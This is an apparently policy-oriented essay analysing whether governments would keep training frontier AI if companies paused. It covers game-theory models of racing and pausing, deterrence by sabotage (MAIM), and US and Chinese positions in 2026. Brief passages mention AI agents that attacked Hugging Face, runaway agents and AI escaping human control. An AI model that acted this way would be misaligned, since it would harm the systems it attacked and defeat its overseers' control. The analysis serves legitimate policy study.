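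Government also makes poor use of the AI it already has. One official who pays for Claude at home told Vincent that 20 minutes with it produces what takes four hours on government systems, where staff could not build agents or connect the AI to their inboxes. This is one anonymous person's estimate, and a research programme with its own computers might avoid the worst of these problems. But an organisation that takes months to install a commercial model would find it hard to develop the next one itself.

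A company pause would itself make it easier for the government to continue, however. It would leave thousands of researchers without frontier models to train and free a great deal of computing capacity, and the government could hire the researchers and rent the machines. The government would also need fewer people than the companies once did, because existing models write most of the code. Anthropic predicted in June that once AI can build its own successors, the pace of progress will depend entirely on compute. The closer AI is to that point when the companies stop, the less a shortage of talent would slow the government.

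To illustrate with invented figures, suppose the length of task that companies' models can finish would have kept doubling every four months, while a government would need a year to set up its programme and would then double that length every eight months. After two years, the companies would have made a 64-fold gain and the government a nearly threefold one. The government would take five years to reach 64-fold, so a company pause would delay that level by three years, provided no rival state got there sooner. If the government could take over a working laboratory with most of its staff, the delay might be only a few months.

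Premise 2 therefore looks plausible for the United States and China if it means that they could eventually resume frontier training. There is much weaker evidence that either could do so quickly against the wishes of its companies' staff. Most other countries lack comparable stocks of compute, so the premise is probably false for them for now.

### The worry about secret programmes

Some people who want AI to slow down worry that a pause by companies would move development into secret government laboratories. The companies publish safety research and describe their models' failures, and outsiders can test the models they sell. If the only new models were secret, researchers outside government could not study them. The public might also not learn of dangerous behaviour in those models, whereas OpenAI admitted that its agents had attacked Hugging Face.

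Secrecy already prevents a model's developers, who know it best, from seeing how governments use it. Claude Gov has a monitor that records how risky each request looks, but Anthropic cannot see the scores or the requests. The Pentagon and its cloud providers do test each model before using it. A presidential memorandum of June 2026 also made "assurance", meaning that AI is reliable and controllable, one of its four pillars, but Kane and Chaudhry point out that it did not name an office to do the work or direct any money to it.

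A secret programme could be less dangerous than the present race, because it would probably be slower and criminals would have less chance to get hold of its models. Companies also keep a good deal secret. A government that hired their safety researchers along with their engineers could continue much of their safety research, and outsiders could still study every model released before the pause.

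Which risk is worse depends on how capable the state programme's models become. While they are weaker than or similar to the ones already on sale, secrecy does outsiders fairly little harm, because they can study comparable models themselves. Once the state's models are much more capable, a few officials would decide whether the most dangerous models in the world were safe, and nobody outside could check. That is a strong reason for a pause to bind governments as well as companies. If governments won't accept that, a law could at least require any state programme to pass the same safety tests as a company and let outside inspectors with security clearance see the results.

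## When rivals prefer to continue and when they prefer to stop

A government that could train frontier models might still decide not to. Premise 3 is that each major state would rather continue than risk falling behind. Whether that is true depends on how valuable a lead is, how harmful it is to be behind, and how likely the technology is to cause a catastrophe that hurts every country, such as an AI system escaping human control. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, can show how these factors weigh against one another.

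### A game with two states

Suppose two states each choose whether to pause or continue, and neither sees the other's choice in advance. If both pause, each scores 0. A state that continues alone gains *G* from its lead, and the state that paused loses *B* from being behind. A catastrophe costs each of them *L*, whoever causes it. Its probability is *r*₁ if one state continues and *r*₂ if both do. *r*₂ is higher, because two programmes can go wrong instead of one and competition gives each a reason to hurry. On average, a state can expect:

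| | Rival pauses | Rival continues |
|---|---|---|
| **State pauses** | 0 | −*B* − *r*₁*L* |
| **State continues** | *G* − *r*₁*L* | −*r*₂*L* |

If the rival pauses, continuing is better than pausing when the value of the lead, *G*, is greater than the danger of building, *r*₁*L*. We call this condition temptation.

If the rival continues, continuing beats pausing when −*r*₂*L* > −*B* − *r*₁*L*, which rearranges to *B* > (*r*₂ − *r*₁)*L*. We can call this condition fear, because the harm of being behind outweighs the risk the state would add by joining in. Only the added risk counts, since the rival's programme creates the rest whatever the state does. The argument that "they will do it anyway" is so strong because a state that stops alone suffers the full harm of being behind but removes only part of the danger.

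If *G* and *B* are both 20 and *L* is 100, temptation disappears once *r*₁ passes 20%, and fear disappears once a second programme adds more than 20 percentage points of risk. The units are invented, and only the relative sizes of the three values matter.

| Risk if one continues / both continue | Continue alone | Pause alone | Both continue | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% / 15% | 10 | −30 | −15 | Prisoner's dilemma |
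| 30% / 40% | −10 | −50 | −40 | Assurance game |
| 30% / 60% | −10 | −50 | −60 | Pausing is always best |

At 10% and 15%, temptation and fear both hold. This is a prisoner's dilemma, named after a story in which police question two suspects separately. Each suspect gets a lighter sentence by betraying the other, whatever the other does, so both talk and end up worse off than if they had kept quiet. Similarly, each state continues and expects −15, although both could have had 0. Trust does not solve this problem, because a state certain that its rival had paused would still score 10 by continuing, instead of 0 by pausing. A pause would need penalties for cheating large enough to cancel that gain.

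At 30% and 40%, fear remains but temptation has gone. Each state wants to pause if its rival does, but would rather join a race (−40) than pause alone (−50). Game theorists call this an assurance game, or a stag hunt, after a story in which hunters catch a stag only if all of them stay at their posts. It is stable for both states to pause or for both to continue, since neither gains by switching alone. Which outcome they reach depends on how likely each thinks the other is to pause. With these numbers, a state does better to pause if it puts that likelihood above 50%. If *r*₂ were 35%, the threshold would rise to 60%, because joining the race would add less danger.

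At risks of 30% and 60%, neither condition holds, and a state does best to pause whatever its rival does. Even if the rival races ahead, pausing yields −50 and racing yields −60. States would need no treaty, only an accurate view of the danger. But governments would have to believe that their own programmes would double the risk, which is a lot to expect.

A fourth combination, temptation without fear, occurs at 10% and 40%. Each state would like to be the only one to continue, but would stop if it were sure the other would continue. This is the game of chicken, and it gives a government a reason to announce that it will never stop, whether or not that is true.

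*Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (Conitzer, 2026) also uses a two-player game, to model the decision whether to let AI build its own successors. It too finds that the type of game changes with the level of risk. So it is a mistake to call AI competition a prisoner's dilemma without saying how large the risk is.

The game leaves out the benefits, such as new medicines, that better AI brings even to a state with no lead. Counting them would make continuing more attractive. On the other hand, the game also leaves out that a state that pauses can start again when it catches its rival continuing. If it does so within the response window, *B* is much smaller than the loss from staying behind for good.

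### When only one state is worried

The two states may disagree about the risk. Suppose one believes the probabilities are 30% and 40%, and the other believes they are 10% and 15%. By its own estimates, the unworried state should continue whatever its rival does. The worried state can foresee this, so it continues too, because it expects −40 if both continue and −50 if it stops alone. The unworried state expects to lose only 15 when both continue, but both states would have preferred a mutual pause.

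The rival does not even have to be unworried, because two worried governments could race if each took the other for a reckless one.

Disagreement on this scale is realistic. In October 2026, Conitzer took part in a working group at an AI safety event that tried to list conditions for accepting self-improving AI. The suggestions ranged from fixing software flaws to ensuring the AI would not send out space probes to take over most of the universe. Conitzer attributes this range to participants imagining quite different outcomes. If specialists who share a concern about safety cannot agree on what might happen, two rival governments are unlikely to arrive at the same *r*₁ and *r*₂ on their own. Evidence of danger that both sides accept might help bring about a pause more than promises would, which is one reason to examine what governments say they believe.

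### The security dilemma

Two states can end up racing even if neither wants to dominate the other. In a security dilemma, the steps one state takes to protect itself make its rival less safe, so the rival takes similar steps. The political scientist Robert Jervis set out the idea in a 1978 article, and *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a simulation study of AI pauses, applies it to the two leading AI powers.

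When a state searches for software flaws, a rival cannot tell whether the search is meant for defence or attack. If the rival then starts its own search, the first state takes this as proof that it was right to begin.

Uncertainty about a rival's progress can have the same effect. Einstein said after the Second World War that he would have done nothing for the atomic bomb if he had known that Germany would fail to build one. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) describes a similar error over long-range missiles. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev, hoping to intimidate the Americans, boasted that factories were turning them out "like sausages", and the US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States raced to catch up, but when it learned the truth in 1961, it had 40 such missiles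 and the Soviet Union had four. By 1965 the United States had more than 1,000.

### How competition raises the risk

The two-state game takes the probabilities of catastrophe as given, but in a race they depend partly on how much caution the competitors give up. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an early model of that choice. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and picks a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. That AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

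A team scores 1 for its own success and 0 for a disaster. If a rival succeeds, it scores 1 − *e*, where *e* measures enmity. At *e* = 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The model is solved when no team can gain by changing its safety level. With μ set to 1, the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give these chances of disaster:

| | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
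|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, *e* = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, *e* = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Two teams, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

These results are useful for comparison, not as forecasts. Setting μ to 1 means that a team can gain as much by dropping all its precautions as by having the greatest possible advantage in skill. The danger falls as skill matters more. Adding competitors raises the risk here, and reducing hostility lowers it, so states have a reason to improve relations even if they never agree to a pause.

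Teams are safest when none of them knows who is ahead, because a team that learns it is close behind has a strong reason to cut corners. Emery-Xu and colleagues found that this danger depends on how decisive a small lead is. When the best performer almost always wins, showing rivals each other's capabilities makes the race more dangerous than if each knows only its own. When luck matters more, doing so makes the race safer, because rivals that learn they are far apart compete less.

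They also found that a race is more dangerous when the loser's carelessness can cause a disaster too. Each competitor then has less reason to be careful, because its caution benefits everyone and a rival's carelessness can undo that benefit. This supports setting *r*₂ well above *r*₁. The historical cases in the paper fit the model, but they were chosen as illustrations, so they are a weak test of it.

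Inspections support a pause by reassuring each state that its rival has stopped, but they could also make a collapse of the pause more dangerous. They may reveal that the two states are almost level, in which case both would resume knowing that a small effort could decide the winner.

Sarah Kreps raises a different objection in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a collection of papers by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025). She argues that the main danger is a long period in which states cannot tell what their rivals have, and that a faster, more open race might end it sooner. By that reasoning, an unverified pause would prolong the most dangerous period. Miles Brundage argues in the same collection that speed itself is the danger, because it makes companies and countries neglect safety. A verified pause would address both concerns by slowing development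 and reducing the uncertainty.

### Models in which stopping is in a state's interest

Some researchers argue that even a selfish state should not race. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, discuss artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as capable as the best people in every intellectual field. They begin with a prisoner's dilemma in which mutual restraint scores 3, racing alone 4, a mutual race 2 and holding back alone 0. They then change the scores in three steps:

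- **The race is more dangerous than its supporters admit.** AI could escape control, help someone seize power, provoke a preventive war or weaken nuclear deterrence. A mutual race drops from 2 to 1.
- **Winning may not bring domination.** A small lead may not be enough, and rivals can steal a model's weights or sabotage its training. Racing alone drops from 4 to 3.
- **Cooperation has benefits of its own.** States could share safety research and reduce the risk of war. Mutual restraint rises from 3 to 5.

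The result is an assurance game. After the first two steps, a state scores 3 against a restrained rival whether it races or holds back, and against a racing rival it scores 1 if it races and 0 if it holds back. Racing is therefore still never worse than holding back. The case against racing depends on the last step, the gains from cooperation, which are the hardest part to demonstrate in advance. However, the first step may be too small, because a state racing alone also risks catastrophe, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum do not lower its score for that risk.

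They take no position on whether a state should race if its rival is certain to. They think such certainty is unrealistic, because a state's own restraint makes its rival less likely to race. They also wrote in 2025 that no race to AGI was under way, citing low government investment and the free movement of researchers. That claim is harder to defend after the Pentagon's 2026 orders for an "AI-first" force, though those orders were mostly about adopting models rather than training them.

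How bad it is to be behind depends a good deal on nuclear weapons. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, the political scientist James Fearon argues that AI will not let a state safely disarm a well-prepared nuclear rival, because nobody could test such an attack in the real world and the defender could use decoys or other ways of delivering its weapons. If Fearon is right, *B* is limited for the United States and China, since neither could safely invade the other even with much better AI. OpenAI's scenario of AI that helps find missile submarines suggests that such a disarming attack might become possible. Karl Mueller, another contributor to the collection, adds that leaders act on what they believe, so a mistaken fear of losing the deterrent could be enough to start a war.

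*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two unequal states, a leader and a laggard. Each either pauses or races to build superintelligence, AI far better than people at nearly all economically important work, and racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. Depending on how bad the catastrophe would be, both states pause, both race, or both would pause if they trusted each other. There is also an outcome that cannot happen between identical states, in which the leader pauses and the laggard races. The leader has a good chance of winning even at a careful pace, so it has little reason to risk catastrophe, while the laggard sees a chance to overtake.

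This would be the worst outcome for American officials who fear that China would use a pause to catch up, but it is not inevitable. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a study of risky technology races, concludes that a laggard that is only moderately hostile, or not very capable, will not use a dangerous technology unless it first catches up with the leader. Roussel and colleagues find that a pause becomes easier to sustain when winning matters less or when nobody is sure that superintelligence is possible.

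They argue that fear of losing control is growing, and their evidence includes a poll in which 64% of Americans opposed building superintelligence until it is safe. Two of them are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition. A defence ministry may estimate the risk quite differently from the public.

Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, ask when a state that has joined an agreement would break it. They assign a value of 1 to continued compliance and 0 to losing the race or to a catastrophe. In their model, once one side cheats and the other finds out, both race. A state gains by cheating if the value of winning, multiplied by the chance of avoiding catastrophe and by its own chance of winning, exceeds 1.

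Suppose keeping the agreement is worth 1, winning is worth 1.5, defeat and catastrophe are both worth 0, and the risk of catastrophe is 10%. A state should then cheat only if it thinks its chance of winning, barring catastrophe, is above 74%, because 1.5 × 0.9 × 0.74 is about 1. If winning were worth 2, a 56% chance would be enough. An agreement can therefore survive without perfect inspections, provided they catch a breakout before it produces a commanding lead. Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that it is unrealistic to treat defeat as being as bad as catastrophe, and that doing so makes cheating look less attractive than it is.

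The same calculation shows why a leading state may refuse to sign. A state with an 80% chance of winning a prize worth 1.5 would sign only if it put the risk of catastrophe above about 17%. A state that is behind and wants a pause more could offer concessions to make up the difference.

### The claim that pausing always loses

A strategy is dominated if another one does better whatever the rival chooses. In the two-state game, pausing is dominated only if temptation and fear both hold, as they do in the prisoner's dilemma but not in the assurance game. Some critics nevertheless think no estimate of the danger could make a pause rational. *Why I Think Pause is Impossible*, an online essay, calls pausing a "robustly dominated strategy".

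According to one of the essay's two main arguments, rivals usually cooperate because they expect to deal with each other again, and one that cheats loses the benefits of future cooperation. But the first state to build superintelligence might never need its rivals' cooperation again, so the threat of losing it would not deter anyone. This is a serious problem in a prisoner's dilemma. It matters much less in an assurance game, where a state that trusts its rival prefers to pause even if the two will never deal with each other again.

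The author's other argument is that a state cannot know how likely its rival is to cheat, so it should choose the option with the smallest possible regret, meaning the gap between what it got and the best it could have got. Cheating looks safer by this measure, because a state that pauses might end up permanently under a rival's control, whereas one that cheats risks only sanctions or an attack.

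That comparison leaves out catastrophe. In the assurance game, a state that pauses while its rival continues scores −50 instead of the −40 it would have scored by continuing, a regret of 10. A state that continues while its rival pauses scores −10 instead of the 0 it would have scored by pausing, which is also a regret of 10, so the rule favours neither choice. At 30% and 60%, it favours pausing. One commenter argued that a state that cheats and loses control of its AI loses along with everyone else. The author agreed that this would make winning a gamble instead of a clear reward, but replied that states still could not tell whether a rival was using its computers for safety research or for a breakout.

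The essay also raises the concern that a pause would let whoever is most reckless gain an advantage, such as a state that isn't worried about AI's risks. This is the essay's strongest point, and it shows that a pause can fail, but not that every state would be foolish to want one.

### Deterrence by sabotage

If promises are not enough, states might stop one another by force. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. A state that tries to dominate the world through AI threatens its rivals whether it succeeds or loses control of the AI, so they have reason to disable its project first. If every state expects this response, that should deter them all from trying.

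The proposed measures escalate, starting with spying on what a rival is building. Insiders or hackers may then quietly damage a training run, for example by corrupting the data or making chips fail more often. The next steps are open cyberattacks on power or cooling, then missile strikes on data centres. Hendrycks and colleagues think this threat already exists. A data centre above ground cannot withstand hypersonic missiles, and one deep underground would take three to five times as long to build. To keep the standoff stable, they want states to make clear what would provoke an attack, put data centres far from cities and let rivals inspect them.

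The threat of sabotage makes a lead less attractive. In the prisoner's dilemma above, continuing alone was worth 10. Suppose that a sabotaged project is worth −15 to its owner, and that the rival's sabotage succeeds with probability *q*. Continuing alone is then worth 10(1 − *q*) − 15*q*, which is below 0 if *q* exceeds 40%. A credible threat could therefore turn the prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game, even if nobody became more worried about AI.

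Hendrycks and colleagues reject a moratorium because militaries want dangerous capabilities and, without verification, each side would suspect the other of secret work. But Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), which relies on the threat of sabotage, also requires states to detect secret projects. If espionage and inspections can expose a bid for dominance in time, they could also help police a pause. MAIM adds a way to punish violations, so it is better seen as a possible way to enforce a pause than as an alternative to verifying one.

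Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that threats to sabotage rivals' AI projects would deter them for long. Better algorithms and chips will eventually let developers do the same training without huge data centres, which would leave fewer obvious targets. State-backed projects may also become very hard to hack, especially if they use AI to fix their own software. The only remaining threat would then be a missile strike on a nuclear power, perhaps based on a mistaken report about what a building contained. Threats of sabotage also deter only if leaders on all sides know about them and agree on what would trigger an attack.

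Covert sabotage has a further weakness as a deterrent, because a developer who mistakes it for a bug will fix the bug and try again. Hendrycks and colleagues, however, count it as an advantage that an attack can pass for an accident, since training runs often go wrong anyway. Even if the victim recognises an attack, it may be hard to trace. Mueller points out that this makes it difficult to deter attacks on AI projects by threatening to retaliate, and a state that blamed the wrong rival could start a conflict.

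Despite these objections, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum do not reject deterrence outright. A race would also raise the risk of nuclear war, and they could not determine which danger was greater. They think sabotage might give states time to negotiate, unless the hostility it caused made negotiation impossible.

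## What the United States, China and other governments have said and done

Whether two rivals can stop together depends on how dangerous each thinks AI is and what each would do if the other stopped. Outsiders have to infer both from what officials say and what governments do. Actions are usually better evidence than speeches, because a government that restricts its own companies gives something up. In 2026 the American and Chinese governments both publicly refused to slow AI development, but both also restricted AI at home and discussed its dangers with each other.

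### The American refusal and how it softened

On 8 September, four days before Amodei published his essay on pacing, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent dismissed the idea of a pause. "We can't pause," said Bessent, who was due to lead the American side in AI talks with China. "You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a paper from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, offers two readings of his remark. The hopeful one is that a Chinese offer would change his mind, which would put the United States in something like the assurance game. The other is that American policy would stay the same whatever China did.

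Trump gave a different reason for rejecting the slowdown. On 14 September he argued that China would benefit from American restrictions, and called opposition to AI and data centres a "SICK conspiracy", according to MeriTalk. On 22 September he said of superintelligence at the UN General Assembly, "We're going to encourage it, not rein it in." According to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*, he seemed unaware of the word's technical meaning. In the same speech he announced that American documents would from then on call all AI "super intelligence". The speech is therefore good evidence that he did not want general limits on AI, but it reveals little about whether he wants machines far beyond human ability.

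The next day the heads of two leading AI companies told the UN Security Council that they were willing to slow down, and asked governments to agree on safety rules, according to Scripps News' *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (2026). The Pentagon's Cameron Stanley made his remark about "unilateral disarmament" that same day, hours before Xi Jinping was due to arrive for a summit with Trump. Stanley said the American tech sector was ahead and would stay ahead.

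By November Trump sounded milder. After meeting Xi in Shenzhen on the 19th, he said that the two had agreed on some "joint guardrails" and that both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes". He would accept reasonable rules, but not ones that would destroy "trillions of dollars of value". On the day of the meeting, however, he told foreign leaders that the United States opposed "any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg. *Bessent* (Frudd 2026) also quotes him as saying "whoever wins SI wins", a belief that strengthens both the temptation to continue and the fear of stopping alone. Over two months he had moved from refusing limits to accepting mild ones, but none of his remarks concerned the pace of training.

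By then Bessent had also begun to argue that Chinese models were being used in cyberattacks and that the best defence was for American laboratories to "continue at the frontier". This fits the less hopeful reading of his September remark, since existing open-weight models would remain available even if China promised to stop training. Such a promise would at least keep them from improving, but Bessent did not discuss that possibility.

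### The task force and the unofficial licences

On 4 October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Its stated purpose is to ensure that America "continues to lead the World" (Associated Press, *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton*, 2026). Clayton, who is in charge of reviewing American AI policy, expressed premise 3 when he told the Wall Street Journal that "The risk of not being first is high", according to The News International's *Trump's Super Intelligence Force*.

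The White House has not released detailed terms for the "Super Intelligence Force". Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* describes a reported charter that gives the group 120 days to write a report, so Trump should receive it early in 2027. The group will examine risks to banks, power, water and emergency services, and whether laboratories should have to tell the government about security breaches and attempts to get round safeguards. It will also examine the harm excessive regulation might do. The Pentagon's Emil Michael is a vice chair, and Hegseth is a member. The reported charter does not mention negotiating a pause with China or how to verify one.

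The US government has been stricter in practice than in its speeches. The Center for American Progress describes a secret, de facto licensing system for frontier models that developed over a few months in 2026. Under this system, the government kept Anthropic's two newest models off the market for weeks and got OpenAI to agree to a controlled release of GPT-5.6. The system exempted Chinese open-weight models, so American developers faced tighter limits in the United States than Chinese developers did.

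A government that opposes "reining in" AI has therefore already held back its own companies' products at some commercial cost, but it did so after the models existed. Release controls restrict who may use a model, so officials who want the strongest models for American agencies and not for foreigners would favour them. These controls are weak evidence that Washington would accept a limit on training.

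### The Sanders bill and the armed forces

The main American proposal to write a pause into law is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, introduced it on 23 September. The bill would permanently ban superintelligence and pause the development of advanced AI until a new federal department was running and had written safety rules. Companies building advanced AI would need a federal charter and would have to open their systems, staff and facilities to regulators. Violators could get up to 20 years in prison.

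Sanders and Casar have defined superintelligence in two different ways. Their press release, reprinted in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, defines it as AI that exceeds human performance "across most domains". Their short summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, includes AI that only matches people "across a broad range" of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. Some existing models might arguably meet the second definition, in which case the permanent ban would cover products already on sale.

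It is also unclear whether the bill would bind the armed forces. Sanders and Casar apply the ban to any "person or entity" and do not mention the Pentagon or the intelligence agencies in their summary. American courts presume that "person" in a statute excludes the federal government unless Congress indicates otherwise, a rule the Supreme Court applied to the Postal Service in 2019. "Entity" is broader and might include an agency, but the penalties suggest that the drafters had companies in mind. According to *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* (Tom's Guide, 2026), the prison terms are for certain company decision-makers and unaffiliated individuals, groups that do not include a general running a secret training programme.

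The bill would still affect the military indirectly, because the Pentagon buys its frontier models from companies that would have to stop developing them. But if the bill doesn't cover government agencies, it would stop the companies and leave the government's own AI development legal. That is the outcome expected by those who argue that governments would keep developing AI for military and cyber reasons. A sentence explicitly covering the defence department and the intelligence services would remove the doubt but make the bill harder to pass.

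Several employees of AI companies endorsed Sen. Bernie Sanders's bill, but the Los Angeles Times article *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) described it as unlikely to pass a Republican Congress. In November it was still in committee. Casar wanted Democrats to make the bill a priority if they retook Congress, though Trump could still veto it.

Much narrower bills on military AI include exceptions for the Pentagon. Senator Elissa Slotkin's bill would limit autonomous weapons but let the defence secretary waive the limits in "extraordinary circumstances". Klare, an expert quoted in Responsible Statecraft's *Lawmakers pump brakes on military AI*, defends the exceptions as strict but concedes that the department "will always find a way to get around Congress".

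### What Chinese officials and advisers have said

Beijing first responded to Amodei two days after his essay. A foreign ministry spokesperson accused American AI executives of spreading "threat narratives" and provoking confrontation, according to The Insider, a Russian news site relaying the Washington Post. A column in the Global Times, a Communist Party newspaper, called the proposal a Cold War tactic and said the companies really wanted to slow China down, preserve American dominance and exclude China from writing the rules.

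Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, published an article the same weekend in a magazine under China's internet regulator. He wrote that some countries use talk of national security to deny others advanced technology, and that AI has become a new arena for rivalry between great powers. Chen probably wrote the article before Amodei's essay appeared, and the passages The Insider quotes concern American restrictions on chips and software, although The Insider presents them as a response to the slowdown proposal. The article is better evidence of how the ministry already saw American AI policy than of its view of a pause.

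In June, Chinese academics had questioned Anthropic's motives. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) points out that Anthropic filed for its share sale three days before it called for the option of a pause, and released two new models five days after. It adds that a pause would make it harder for new companies to enter the market. It also cites David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, who accused the company of using fear to suppress cheaper open-source competitors.

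The most detailed Chinese response came at a forum in Hong Kong on 2 December, two days after Amodei disclosed that Anthropic was postponing the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security. Gao Wen, who directs the Peng Cheng Laboratory in Shenzhen and sits on China's national advisory committee on AI strategy, said that "development is paramount." Faisal (2026), in *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research*, reports that Gao would restrict only systems able to exceed their original design parameters or change their own objectives. That exception could be large, since an AI that builds its own successor might well do both.

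Gong Ke, who heads a Chinese institute on AI strategy, said that evidence and market forces should set the pace, and proposed treating AI like civil aviation, with strict safety rules and plenty of innovation. Gong opposes stopping, but aviation regulators sometimes ground aircraft. In March 2019 China became the first country to ground the Boeing 737 MAX, after two crashes, and other regulators followed. Xue Lan of Tsinghua University, who chaired the panel, was more cautious and warned that companies may not know in advance when a model will cross the boundaries they have set. All three men advise the government or run institutes close to it, but none of them decides its policy.

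### What China restricts at home

China regulates AI products more heavily than the United States does. In *China is scared of AI* (2026), Kyle Chan, who studies Chinese technology policy, writes that most new models for the public must be registered with the government and pass a series of tests before release. He adds that developers must label AI-generated content and limit how humanlike their chatbots are. The government worries about fake videos of leaders, wrong answers about Taiwan or Tiananmen Square, harm to children, and anything that might start a mass movement.

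China's 2023 measures on generative AI apply only to services offered to the public, so they do not limit what a laboratory may train or apply to a model built for the army. They do show that Beijing can make its companies wait for permission. If Beijing ever agreed to a pause, it would already have a regulator that AI companies are used to obeying.

### Whether China is running the same race

According to Chan, leading American companies focus on AI that improves itself, and their leaders think progress might soon escape human control. Chinese companies also work on such AI, but they have less computing power and progress more slowly, so they believe that point is still a long way off. Chinese policymakers seem to agree, and put more of their effort into securing supply chains and spreading AI throughout the economy.

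If Chan is right, the two governments face the same choice but estimate its risks differently. A government that expects no runaway AI soon sees little danger in its own programme, so it has little reason to stop. But it should also be less afraid of a rival's short lead, which makes stopping less risky. It is hard to say which effect is stronger. Chinese companies are trying to speed up, but they might be doing that for commercial reasons alone.

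Chinese officials worry about cyberattacks. This year they warned the public that OpenClaw, a popular tool for running AI agents, could leak data. Anthropic's Mythos alarmed them more, and the head of China's main security agency issued a rare warning that AI-led attacks could reach critical infrastructure. An American security firm then used AI to build an experimental tool for breaking into accounts on WeChat, which has 1.4 billion users. Chinese state media widely covered the July attack on Hugging Face. Xi spoke of "loss of control" that month, and a senior internet official later warned of "extreme loss of control".

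These fears need not lead to a pause, because each government has more reason to want the other country's companies to slow down than to slow its own. The Center for American Progress thinks the Communist Party probably sees the greatest danger in an American laboratory rushing out a model under pressure from investors, because the party believes it has its own laboratories under control. Bessent calls the Chinese models the dangerous ones.

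The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, an essay from around mid-2025, blames Washington for the idea that whoever builds human-level AI first gains a decisive advantage. It says officials in Beijing knew of the idea but had probably not thought through its implications. If they came to believe it, they would have a reason to race, or even to act against Taiwan, where TSMC makes the chips that American developers depend on. The essay also describes China's leading AI companies as civilian firms with little or no connection to the military. Researchers have since found requests to deploy commercial models in Chinese military tenders, which makes that description harder to defend.

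Chan and the Cairo Review both describe China's closed government from the outside. Nothing Chan reports rules out a secret Chinese programme to build superintelligence, and a cautious American planner will give that possibility some weight. Still, there is no public evidence of such a programme, and people who claim that China would never stop developing AI often assume that it wants what American laboratories want.

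### Whether a pause looks like containment

A country that is behind in AI may see a freeze as a way to keep it behind. Chinese officials have particular reason to think so, because the United States has restricted China's access to advanced chips since October 2022. According to the Cairo Review, the aim is to slow down Chinese AI companies. Amodei, the best-known advocate of pacing, had argued for denying chips to authoritarian states before he called for a slowdown. A Chinese official who remembered that could reasonably suspect that the slowdown was meant to contain China.

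Trump, however, thinks restrictions would help China. He has in mind limits on American companies alone, while the Chinese critics have in mind limits on China on top of the existing chip restrictions. A pause that bound both countries could in principle answer both complaints, if China got something in return for accepting its present position.

Chinese state television set two conditions for talks in a post around the start of September. The first was to distinguish a "genuine security threat" from "merely technological competition". The second was for Washington to prove that any rules would bind its own companies, through published rules and outside audits. The broadcaster also proposed joint testing, and possibly regulation, of capabilities that could do serious harm.

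The Center for American Progress thinks the United States had mostly met the second condition because it already restricted American models more than Chinese ones. That seems generous, since the American framework was still secret and the law the Center cites on outside audits is an Illinois law that requires none before 2028. The first condition may be harder to meet, because a model that finds flaws in a rival's software is both a security threat and a commercial product.

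### What Trump and Xi agreed

Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November. Before the September meeting, American officials suggested that American and Chinese laboratories police themselves and share information about AI cyberattacks. After the meeting, according to Axios, the United States announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents.

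If runaway agents from an American laboratory attacked a Chinese power company, Washington could use such a channel to explain quickly that it had not ordered the attack. But the two countries have a mixed record with hotlines. In February 2023 China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon. The channel also does not limit what AI systems either country trains.

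The main result in November was an understanding on human control. Bessent said on the 20th that the two presidents had agreed that people should always take part in military decisions made with AI, and that AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions". The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports that he called it one of the main achievements of Trump's trip. China's state news agency, Xinhua, gave a different account, carried in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), in which Xi told Trump that the two countries should work together to prevent security risks and ensure that AI "remains under human control".

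Bessent was talking about who orders an attack. Xinhua's phrase is broader and could also cover the danger of AI escaping its developers. No written statement released after the talks contained the military agreement, so outsiders can't check either account against a shared text. When Xi and President Biden agreed in November 2024 that people should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, both governments included that agreement in their published summaries.

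TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how the understanding would work or be monitored. The two governments would have to decide which actions are "major" and how much a person must do in deciding on them. An officer who approves a list of a thousand targets is at least formally involved in the decision. Pentagon policy already required human judgement over the use of force, and in late September Hegseth had announced a new Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the use of AI and drones. The understanding probably requires little of either side, which may be why they could reach it.

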